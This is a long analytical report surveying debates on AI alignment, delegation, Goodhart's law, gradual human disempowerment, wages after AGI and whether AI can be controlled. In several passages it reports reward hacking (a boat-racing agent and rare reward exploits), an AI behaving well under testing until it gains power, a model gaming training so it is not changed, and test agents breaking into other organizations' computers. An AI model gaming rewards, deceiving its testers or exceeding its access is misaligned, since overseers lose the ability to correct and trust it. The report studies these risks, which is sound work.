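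An example invented for this report shows how an AI agent's ability to examine more options can make up for imperfect alignment. A woman looking for a flat has time to view 5, which she can judge perfectly by her own standards. If the value of flats to her follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 5 will on average be 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical flat. An AI agent can examine 100, and the one it ranks highest will on average score 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on the agent's scale. The correlation between the agent's scores and hers is r, which ranges from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement. Her expected gain from the agent's choice is 2.51r standard deviations.

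She does better by delegating if 2.51r is greater than 1.16, which requires a correlation r above about 0.46, well short of perfect alignment. With r = 0.9 she can expect a gain of 2.26, nearly twice what she would manage alone. With r = −0.2, meaning that the agent slightly prefers what she dislikes, she can expect −0.50 and would do better to pick a flat at random. Greater capability increases both the benefit from a roughly aligned agent and the harm from a hostile one. If the agent could examine 1,000 flats, the correlation she needs would fall to about 0.36, but the expected result at r = −0.2 would worsen to −0.65.

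All the benefit comes from the longer list, because on the same 5 flats the agent would do worse than she does unless r were 1. Herrmann and colleagues note that you gain by delegating even to someone who is trying to harm you if the worst option open to them is better for you than the best of your own. But the options open to an agent can also include some much worse than any you had.

Better information is not always enough to make up for different values. In one of their examples, Alice must decide whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and by always opening it she gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding, but his own payoff is hers with either 4 added or 3 subtracted, at random. If she lets him decide, their list of cases gives her 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself. (The score they print for Bob makes him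 look considerably worse, apparently because they left two of his successes out of the sum.)

### Goodhart's law

The flat-hunting example depends heavily on the bell curve. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A mild version of this is already present in the formula. The flat that scores 2.51 on the agent's scale is worth only 2.51r to the woman, because some of its high score is error. But as long as r is positive, searching harder still makes her better off.

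Selecting for ever higher scores can fail to find better options if the scores' errors are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve would allow. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats an option's score as its true value plus an independent error, and considers accepting only options that score above a rising threshold. If the errors are light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected value of the accepted options rises indefinitely with the threshold. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, and more so than the values, it eventually falls back to the average for all options, because an enormous score is then nearly always the result of one enormous error.

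The flat hunter could run into this with an agent that seems almost perfectly aligned. Suppose it ranks flats exactly as she would, except that one listing in a hundred has a misprint, such as an extra zero in the floor area, that makes an ordinary flat look fabulous. Among 100 listings, there is a 63% chance of at least one misprint. If there is one, the agent picks a misprinted flat, which is on average no better than any other. Her expected gain is therefore only 37% of 2.51, or about 0.92, which is less than she would get by viewing 5 flats herself. She could expect 1.53 if she told the agent to stop after 20 listings, but almost nothing if it looked at 1,000.

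Something like this already happens. Kwa and colleagues cite an AI system that learned to get a high score in a boat-racing video game without finishing the course. They also examined two publicly available reward models, which developers train on human judgements and use to score a language model's answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers doubt that errors are independent of true value and warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. Developers commonly penalize a model for straying far from its original behaviour. This penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model could behave normally nearly all the time and still get a huge average reward from a few rare exploits.

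*I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a contribution to an online discussion of Carlsmith's work, argues that the usual statement of Goodhart's law wrongly assumes people have a fixed set of true values for the agent's score to match or miss. The flat hunter may not know how much she minds traffic noise until she has lived with it. This is a fair objection to treating r as a precise number. It gives optimists little reassurance, though, because an agent that chooses for someone whose preferences are unsettled will partly determine what they become.

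How much misalignment we can tolerate also depends on how much we delegate. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a person can rationally delegate every possible decision only if she would come to agree with the agent's preferences once she learned what it believed and valued. Delegating one kind of decision may require much less agreement. They add that people can learn by trial and error when to delegate, but are less able to do so as the stakes rise. An optimist can therefore be relaxed about agents that only find flats, but Ngo worries about a world in which people have delegated most important decisions, which is much closer to delegating every decision.

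### Whether AI agents have values of their own

Ngo's conclusion depends on AI agents having values that can differ from ours, but LaCroix holds that an AI agent, unlike a human employee, has no inherent values, only an objective that somebody programmed. He thinks misalignment arises because nobody can specify an objective completely, or because people lack information about what the system is doing. For him the important question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and he wants institutions to keep renegotiating the answer.

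Whether we call an agent's behavior a value or a side effect of a badly chosen score often makes little difference. If the care agent always puts safety first, the old man is stuck on the ground floor either way. The distinction matters more when somebody tries to correct the agent. A badly specified thermostat doesn't resist repair, but an agent that plans to bring about some outcome has a reason to avoid changes that would prevent that outcome.

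Some evidence suggests that current models do more than repeat borrowed opinions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether a single consistent scale of preferences could account for the choices that language models state across many scenarios. More capable models appeared to have more coherent preferences. This falls well short of showing that models pursue goals of their own, because stated choices are an imperfect guide to how a system will act.

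Another doubt is that AIs may well have values, but largely human ones, because they learn from human writing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that current methods produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward during training. They often compare training to natural selection, which never gave people a desire to spread their genes as such. Carlsmith replies that natural selection couldn't have given early humans that desire, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. He argues that language models acquire concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early, so training can shape their motives around those concepts.

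He also thinks that people worried about AI often read the evidence in one direction. They count bizarre behaviour by chatbots as a sign that alignment is hard, but not the much more common good behaviour as a sign that it is easy. When models do misbehave, he finds that they mostly do it for recognizable reasons, such as finishing a task or playing a role. (What agents have done in experiments and in real incidents is a large subject of its own.)

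These are good reasons to doubt that AI values must be alien, but they don't show that AI values will be good. A system can understand honesty perfectly without being motivated by it. Carlsmith himself thinks it quite plausible that we would find these systems' motives strange if we really understood how they make decisions. Human writing also records plenty of cruelty and fraud, so values learned from it wouldn't necessarily be ones we would want a powerful system to have.

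### Whether anything less than a perfect match is fatal

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even slightly strange values would be disastrous in a superintelligent AI, because it could take over the world and reshape it to suit those values. Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is fragile in this sense. An AI that understood everything about a good life except boredom, for instance, might give us one ideal experience repeated forever. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law. Two sets of values can lead to the same choices in every ordinary situation but completely different ones when an agent has the power to rearrange everything.

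In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why only AIs should need values that exactly match ours to be trusted with the future. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life inside a machine that simulates wonderful experiences. Utilitarians who want to maximize pleasure have much in common with those who want only to minimize suffering, but given unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it. If any mismatch in values is fatal, people can't trust each other with the future either, or even their own later selves, since reading a book may change their values. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion. He thinks people may reach similar values on reflection, but notes that nobody has shown they will.

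Much of the danger from AI agents with their own values seems to come from unlimited power. Humans with different values have often lived together tolerably well when none of them could impose their will on the rest. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, imagines people who are kind, cooperative and meticulously law-abiding, but whose main wish is to fill their own houses with paperclips. ("Clippy" is the nickname of an imaginary AI that turns everything, including us, into paperclips.) Most liberals would leave these people alone, because liberals object to killing, stealing and overthrowing governments, but are much less sure that they may object to what others do with their own property. So an AI with very different values from ours might still be a decent neighbour if it respected the same boundaries.

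Carlsmith stresses that he is not predicting that misaligned AIs would behave like this. In his introduction to the series that includes both essays, he also warns readers not to let philosophical sympathies replace concrete predictions about whether AI will kill people. The example of the paperclip lovers shows that agents with different values can avoid conflict, but an AI would do so only if it were motivated to respect boundaries or too weak to ignore them.

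His later reply to Yudkowsky and Soares explains how that might work. Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI which optimized the whole future would need exactly the right values. He thinks developers should instead try to build AIs that follow instructions safely, which includes letting people shut them down or change them. Such an AI would need to refuse certain actions reliably, much as an honest accountant refuses to steal from clients even if she doesn't share their long-term hopes. Its motives could be odd as long as it refused in the situations it actually met. Developers could also restrict what it was able to do, so that going rogue would be difficult and likely to fail.

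This is a much easier standard to meet than perfect agreement about the future, and it fits the flat-hunting example, in which an agent with limited scope was useful at a correlation well below 1. But people will also want agents that pursue long-term results with determination. An agent that has to make money without breaking the law will often earn less than one that breaks it and gets away with it. The harder an agent pursues profit, the more valuable any loophole in its scruples becomes. Carlsmith concedes this tension. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down chances to gain power.

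In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one participant takes a more relaxed view and compares AIs to a growing population. Every new person has somewhat different values and reduces everyone else's relative power, but more people also bring more trade and invention. He therefore doubts he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion. He expects much the same of human-level AIs, unless they are warlike or combine against humans. Another participant answers that most people care about one another at least a little, and that a society in which 90% of people would lie and steal whenever they would benefit would be a catastrophe. The first replies that Adam Smith's baker, who sells bread out of self-interest, would obey the law for the same reason. This reply applies only to AIs that need something from people or that people can punish.

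## The objection that economies and states may stop serving people

Adam Smith's baker serves his customers because he needs their money. In the same way, companies need workers and buyers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so both have to give people at least some of what they want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove these needs bit by bit. The term means people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover.

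Unlike Ngo's worry, this one doesn't require agents with misaligned values. It would remain even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues begin by agreeing with most techno-optimists that today's economies and governments serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer institutions on purpose, by voting or by taking their business elsewhere. But institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to exert any. A tax inspector may apply an absurd rule leniently, and a president who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to wonder whether they will obey. People can easily underestimate how much this dependence protects them, because no society has ever gone without it.

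Companies that replace workers with cheaper AI reduce what those workers can spend, which gives other companies less reason to make things for them. People could lose influence this way even while getting richer. Suppose households do 90% of a country's spending, and automated companies buying chips, electricity and services from one another do the other 10%. If household spending grows by 2% a year and the automated companies' spending by 20%, households will spend about 80% more after 30 years, but their share of the total will have fallen to about 6%. Companies would then give households little weight when deciding what to build. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative loss of influence from an absolute one, in which people can no longer afford even necessities.

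Culture has also depended on people. Until recently only humans could make songs, beliefs and customs and pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI can now produce much of this material and keep people company, and the material that exploits human weaknesses may spread best. A government that taxes AI companies and uses AI for policing and paperwork has much less to fear from a strike or a mutiny.

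Kulveit and colleagues think losses in one of these areas will speed up losses in the others. For example, companies can spend their profits from AI on lobbying for looser rules, which then let them replace more people. Voters might normally stop this, but they will find it harder if AI also produces most of what they read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues add that where institutions already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Their argument is based on incentives rather than a measured trend, and it is more convincing about the direction of the pressure than about its strength.

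### How obedient AIs could bring it about

If one of two competing haulage companies replaces its human route planners with an AI that follows every instruction and does the work for a tenth of the cost, the other loses contracts until it does the same. Both owners get what they asked for, but neither wanted a world in which route planners have no income and no say. Aligning each AI with its owner doesn't solve this problem, because the pressure comes from competition between the owners.

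Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, treated this competition as a form of evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection requires only variety, copying and a difference in how fast the varieties spread. AI agents will vary, and companies and armies will copy the ones that perform best. Hendrycks fears that the best performers will be the agents that replace people, deceive rivals and gather power. They wouldn't need a huge advantage to spread. If a type of agent starts with 1% of the market, and the ratio of its share to its competitors' share grows by 50% each year, it will have half the market in a little over 11 years.

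However, selection can also produce traits people want, as it did when humans turned wolves into dogs. If buyers prefer honest and manageable agents, competition will favour those. Hendrycks's argument therefore works best where buyers care much more about an agent's results than its methods, or can't see its methods.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is mainly about which AIs will spread. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, describes how people could come to depend on them. Once AI runs some operations faster than managers can follow, other companies need AI to keep pace. Handing over more work seems sensible each time because it saves time or money, and a company that refused would immediately be at a disadvantage. The process may begin before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans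 and AI assistants, whose work may reflect human values less well.

People can also lose the ability to resume making decisions they have handed to AI. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), by Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew, argues that an AI which does what its user intends may still leave the user less able to shape what happens later. The paper shows how this could happen in simple simulations where software learned by trial and error which actions to recommend. In a real hospital, doctors might ask an AI for every diagnosis and be satisfied with its correct answers, but after twenty years nobody there could tell if an answer was wrong. The paper calls for AI systems to take account of people's future agency when they act. This might well help, but it would leave AI to judge how much independence people need, which many people would rather judge for themselves.

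### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their money without much help from their citizens. Political scientists call these countries rentier states, and many of them suffer from the resource curse, in which ordinary people do worse than in countries with more varied economies, despite the oil or minerals. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI that can replace workers to have a similar effect. When machines produce the wealth, companies and governments would have less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them, and those already in power would become harder to remove. In the essay that began the series, Drago compares people to the wood that coal replaced as a fuel.

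*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison, but its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both governments provide health care, schooling and many public jobs, while giving citizens little say in how they are ruled. The two countries illustrate Kulveit and colleagues' relative loss of influence better than they illustrate destitution. A state that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them, but it can decide how well to do so.

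Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. This suggests that timing matters, and *Position* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. But a government that lives on such a tax depends less on its citizens, which is what makes rentier states neglect theirs. It would matter a great deal whether voters controlled the money.

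AI companies also face more competition than owners of oil do. An oil field can stay profitable for decades, but an AI company has to keep investing or a rival will overtake it. Most of the gains from AI may therefore go to customers, as Nordhaus found for earlier inventions. But this competition wouldn't create a need for human workers, which is what Drago and Laine think protects people.

### Comparative advantage and the 50-cent hour

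Andreessen doesn't think people will run out of useful work. His manifesto appeals to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's idea that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. He claims that in a free market this "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". He adds that markets pay workers according to their productivity, which technology raises, and that 300 years of history support his view.

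The standard example is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. He hires the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from deals worth far more. The value of what you give up by doing something is called its opportunity cost. Another Econlib article applies this reasoning to AI, noting that people are short of time while AI is short of computing power, or "compute". On this view, using compute for everything AI does better than we do would be wasteful, so some tasks will be left for us.

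The principle of comparative advantage is sound, but it explains who will do which work, not what they will earn. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes this objection and adds that the principle doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who gets the gains from trade.

Suppose the compute needed to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work costs $0.50. No employer will pay her more than that for the hour, because the computer would be cheaper. If she accepts $0.45, the employer saves five cents and she has a job. Both gain from the trade, and this is compatible with the high employment Andreessen predicts. But she earns only $18 for a 40-hour week, and changing occupation won't help if AI is just as cheap in other occupations.

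AI would make many things cheaper, and she might still live on $18 a week if the necessities that now cost her $500 came to cost $15. But housing and food require land and energy, which AI companies want too. If her rent alone stayed at $100 a week, she would have to work 222 hours to pay it, and a week has only 168. Andreessen also opposes a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals". Without that or some other source of money, she would depend on her wage, and comparative advantage does not keep wages above subsistence.

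### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models wages in an economy where a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work and the supply of compute keeps growing. It separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which doesn't. In the model, AI eventually does every type of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it, and some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

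If some bottlenecks were left to people, their output would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew, because there are only so many people, and the economy would stall. It is therefore worth using AI for those tasks as well. This seems to contradict Ricardo, whose reasoning might lead us to expect AI and people to specialize in different bottlenecks. But Restrepo points out that even in Ricardo's own example of two countries trading two goods, a large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price, and AI comes to play the role of that country.

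The result is simplest when all work is bottleneck work. In the long run, total output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute that would be needed to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. Someone whose work would take c units to replicate earns A × c, which for the bookkeeper is $0.50 an hour. All workers together receive the fraction H/(Q + H) of total income. If Q equals H, they get half. If Q is 99 times H, they get 1%, and as Q keeps growing their share approaches zero.

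It is very uncertain how soon this would matter. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. With about 8 billion people, compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match all human brains combined. But AI may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job, and then workers' share of income would fall sooner. Restrepo also mentions an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would reduce that share to almost nothing.

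Workers may receive a vanishing share of a growing economy without becoming poor. Restrepo shows that total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. He imagines a representative group of workers moving to a zone without AI, where they would produce as much as before. A competitive economy already employs people where they add the most, so their work must be worth at least that much in the economy with AI.

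The bookkeeper can still lose, because this result concerns the total, not each person's wage. Nearly everyone's wage could fall as far as hers only if something else were scarce. For example, people who left for a zone without AI would have to outbid AI companies for farmland and fuel. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in that case, although he expects AI to increase the supply of such resources. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But the bookkeeper rents her home, so her landlord may gain what she loses.

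How workers fare during automation depends on what slows it down. If compute is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but the software takes time to invent, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI can do the last of her tasks.

Restrepo suggests that much of today's work may survive because it isn't important enough to automate, though Fortune (2026) reported his paper as arguing that most human work will. This is limited comfort, since people would keep those jobs only because they do them for less than the compute would cost. His title refers to how little our work would matter to the economy, which would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in his model of the future hardly anyone would notice. That supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument even if wages hold up, because workers can't get much from a strike that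 hardly anyone notices.

### Whether scarce compute would keep wages up

Noah Smith gives a more hopeful account in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted in 2026). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. In his example, one unit of compute could provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Using the compute for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the human doctor keeps her job even though AI is five times better at it.

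The example works only if nobody can make another unit of compute for much less than $2,000. If somebody could make one for $300, patients could buy the $1,000 AI appointment for $300. Even if five human appointments were as good as one from the AI, the doctor could charge no more than $60 for each.

Smith responds to the objection that compute will be cheap by arguing that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the opportunity cost of using it for minor tasks rises without limit. But in Restrepo's basic model, the price of compute in terms of goods settles at a level A no matter how rich society becomes, and wages stop rising too.

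But Restrepo's second model, in which AI also does scientific research, fits Smith's view better. Better technology makes each unit of compute more productive, and the formulas imply that wages rise with that productivity. Suppose compute grows by 10% a year, and β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, equals 1. Wages then grow by about 10% a year and output by about 20%. Workers would get a shrinking share of output, but their pay would double roughly every seven years. So Smith may be right that people will prosper, even if Kulveit and colleagues are right that they will lose influence.

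Smith says that good jobs are possible but not guaranteed. He takes horses seriously as a counterexample. They always had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it didn't save them once people found better uses for the urban land and human effort that horses required. The danger he sees for humans is that, if AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. He recalls that growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

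Smith doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI, because chip factories are so hard to build and their costs have doubled about every four years. Still, he wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. This is a considerable retreat from Andreessen's guarantee, since the market now needs government help. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, an early reply to Smith, objects more generally that simplifying assumptions which suit familiar economies break down when AI is strong enough; Smith's caveat about energy is a good example.

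### Capital, votes and AI advisers

People who lost their wages could still own capital. In Restrepo's model nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, and he suggests sharing it through a universal income or by treating compute as a public resource. Either policy would help the bookkeeper far more than comparative advantage would. But many households now own very little capital, and Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning it won't prevent disempowerment. Shareholders who can't follow what their AI managers are doing may collect dividends for years without making any real decision. Owning capital also protects people only while the state's courts and police enforce their claims to it.

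People could also protect themselves by voting. Smith thinks most governments would tax AI's owners or limit its use of resources before they let their citizens starve, and in a democracy that seems likely. Voters might find it harder to stop a slower decline. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible future in which elections continue but representatives only approve what algorithms recommend. Politicians in this future focus on visible emergencies, and nobody deals with people's gradual loss of their economic role. The paper is speculative and treats this outcome as far more inevitable than it can show, but governments have neglected other slow problems in the same way.

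A more promising reply is that AI could strengthen citizens too. A tenant could have as good a lawyer as her landlord, and a voter could have an adviser that reads every bill. Krier's personal agents would serve a similar purpose, and Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with the competition. People would still face the principal-agent problem with their own delegates. Good advice also can't replace bargaining power. An AI negotiator may win a trade union the best deal available, but it has little leverage if a strike costs the employer nothing. Such advisers would probably help most if people used them early, to secure legal rights and a share of ownership while employers and governments still needed them.

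Even a large loss of influence need not last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment, since we depend on electricity companies and still regulate them. The loss would be permanent only if people also had no realistic way to recover their influence. The paper also notes that a single measure of human influence doesn't show how that influence is divided among people. Many people have very little influence today, so a fair comparison would be with their actual position, not an ideal democracy.

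*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption it finds in several accounts of gradual disempowerment, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. This is a weakness in those accounts because people who lose their livelihoods may strike, riot or elect governments that restrict AI, and they might do so while those governments still depend on them. They seem more likely to react in time if wages drop suddenly than if they grow richer every year while their share of the economy shrinks, as in the example of household spending.

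## Two optimist answers: AI under human direction and AI as successor

Optimists have two replies to the worry that AI will take over decisions from people. Many say this won't happen, because people will direct AI as they direct other machines. A few say that it may well happen and that we needn't count it as a loss. These replies contradict each other, which is easy to miss because both encourage people to keep building AI.

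Andreessen mixes the two answers. He borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land for how markets and technology drive each other's growth, and he says the machine "works for us". But Land, whom Andreessen lists among his patron saints, described capitalism in his 1990s essays as an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human resources, and he did not expect anything human to survive the process.

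Andreessen's evidence against this is that the machine has raised living standards for hundreds of years, but it has needed people to run it throughout.

### AI as normal technology

The most developed case that people will stay in charge comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who had previously criticized exaggerated claims about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI, though important, is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

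"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, because new methods have to be turned into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to rearrange their work around them. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and nearly 40 years passed before the benefits showed up in productivity statistics. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in real use. The tool had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

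Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing how many people use AI with how much they use it. They cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that workers were about 25% more productive in the hours they used AI. At that rate, even using AI for a fifth of working hours would raise productivity by only 5%.

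Slow adoption gives people time, but it doesn't show that they will stay in control afterwards. To argue that they can, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Many AI safety researchers doubt this and try to ensure that powerful systems will have good aims. To limit an agent's power, a company can give it access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, install automatic cut-offs, or have a simpler, more reliable system watch over it.

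They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and monitoring the results, much as factory workers now look after machines that do what their predecessors did by hand. They don't expect a person to approve every action. A company that tried this would either end up approving actions without really checking them or lose business to a less careful rival. Supervisory jobs would partly answer Kulveit and colleagues' worry about disempowerment, since employers would still depend on the people doing them. How much influence people kept would depend on how many supervisors were needed. If one person could supervise a thousand agents, most people might have no part in the work.

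Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do much to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Self-driving cars support this view. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise had its licence revoked and fell behind. They offer social media as a counterexample. A teenager's unhappiness is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than an injury is to a car, so neither customers nor regulators promptly held the companies accountable for any harm they did. A gradual loss of human influence would probably be hard to trace too.

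Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, in the sense that further research might show the risk to be zero. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. This argument is convincing for a robot that isn't smart enough to hide what it is doing, but an AI that understood that it was being tested could behave well until it had more power. They treat such deception as an engineering problem, noting that AI can help detect it and that developers can examine a system's internals.

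### How those forecasts stand in late 2026

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the world of 2027 would look much like that of 2025. For the economy, this seemed reasonable in May 2026, when the journalist Derek Thompson observed that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable.

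It is less clear what such figures prove. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis, because it concerns what happens after AI becomes capable. Their position is consistent, but it means that several more years of ordinary growth would be little evidence about who will be in charge later.

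The original essay made two predictions that were more specific. AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The words "against their own interests" make the second prediction hard to refute. If an AI is very good at getting people to donate to charity, for instance, that is weak evidence against the prediction, because people often donate willingly. But an AI could gain a lot of influence by changing opinions that don't harm the people who hold them, such as which candidate to vote for.

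Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded some points about what agents can do. In May 2026, writing with colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, they examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Even so, they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can do certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help.

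In a footnote to their guide to the thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves better at making further improvements. They have continued to doubt that this is close. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes one from August 2026 arguing, on early evidence from two case studies, that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. We can't tell from two case studies how long that will remain true.

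The claim about control has fared worse. According to the guide, controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In 2026, however, AI agents that their developers were testing broke into other organizations' computers. The break-ins also count against the view that the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better ordinary precautions would have prevented the break-ins, and they may be right. But leading AI companies failed to take those precautions even though they had the expertise and strong reasons to do so.

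Since then, Kapoor and Narayanan have had to defend a narrower position on safety than many readers may have taken from the essay. In May 2026 they stressed that their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption but their argument about misuse does not, because criminals can attack companies with AI without first going through the kind of reorganization that slows adoption. To counter misuse, they want many layers of defence throughout society.

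It is also unclear what they mean by control. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives handing AI most of the big decisions in running a company. An executive could still overrule the AI, but if she can't judge its advice, she may have little reason to, and her control would then be only nominal.

### The argument that AI is easy to control

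A different argument for human control is based on how AI is made. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They compared training an AI to raising a child. Parents can't see inside a child's brain and have only crude tools such as praise and punishment, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. AI developers can see and change every number in the model, choose everything it experiences, and wipe its memory between experiments.

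Belrose and Pope also relied on gradient descent, the standard training method. It calculates how a small change in each of the model's billions of numbers would affect its score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve that score. They argued that if part of the model were planning a murder, training would tend to dismantle that part and reuse it for something that raised the score. The argument works well if the plan is a distraction, but less well if planning for the future leads the model to do well in training so that nobody will change it, because then the plan helps the score.

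Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He agreed that developers can look at all the numbers in a model, but argued that this doesn't mean they understand it. A satisfying explanation of why a language model answers "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades of work, while engineers can usually explain quickly why an aeroplane tilts in thin air. *Quick takes on AI is easy to control* makes a similar objection and adds that slow progress in interpreting models undermines the hope that comes from having access to them.

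Byrnes also thought the argument applied only to AIs trained much like language models. He expected future AI to be more like a brain, which changes as it thinks. A person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and her learning in that time needn't remove it. An AI that kept learning might also be a different system by the time an experiment on it had finished. Belrose replied that the argument did not depend on AI resembling a language model. She thought it would hold as long as developers aligned AI by adjusting its internals directly, not just with rewards or instructions.

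Byrnes argued that some people would not control their AI even if doing so were easy. A researcher who badly wants better solar cells may build an AI that pursues them just as strongly, and a few people would like AI to be independent even if humanity died out. So a method of control protects us only if everyone with a dangerous AI uses it, or if everyone else can defend themselves against the few who don't.

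The world's survival until late 2026 is almost no evidence for or against a 1% risk of extinction. But the break-ins are evidence against the claim in the essay's title, though perhaps not against its risk estimate. They happened even though the developers had every advantage that Belrose and Pope described, including full access to their models and endless opportunities for experiments. That access may still make such behaviour easier to correct afterwards than it would be in a human.

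### Land and the appeal to thermodynamics

Land, by contrast, has never expected people to keep control. He disputes the common claim among AI safety researchers that an intelligent system could pursue almost any goal. He argues that a system which uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that puts its efforts into anything else, including human welfare. Hendrycks makes a similar argument about natural selection, but he means it as a warning, while Land sides with the systems that would win.

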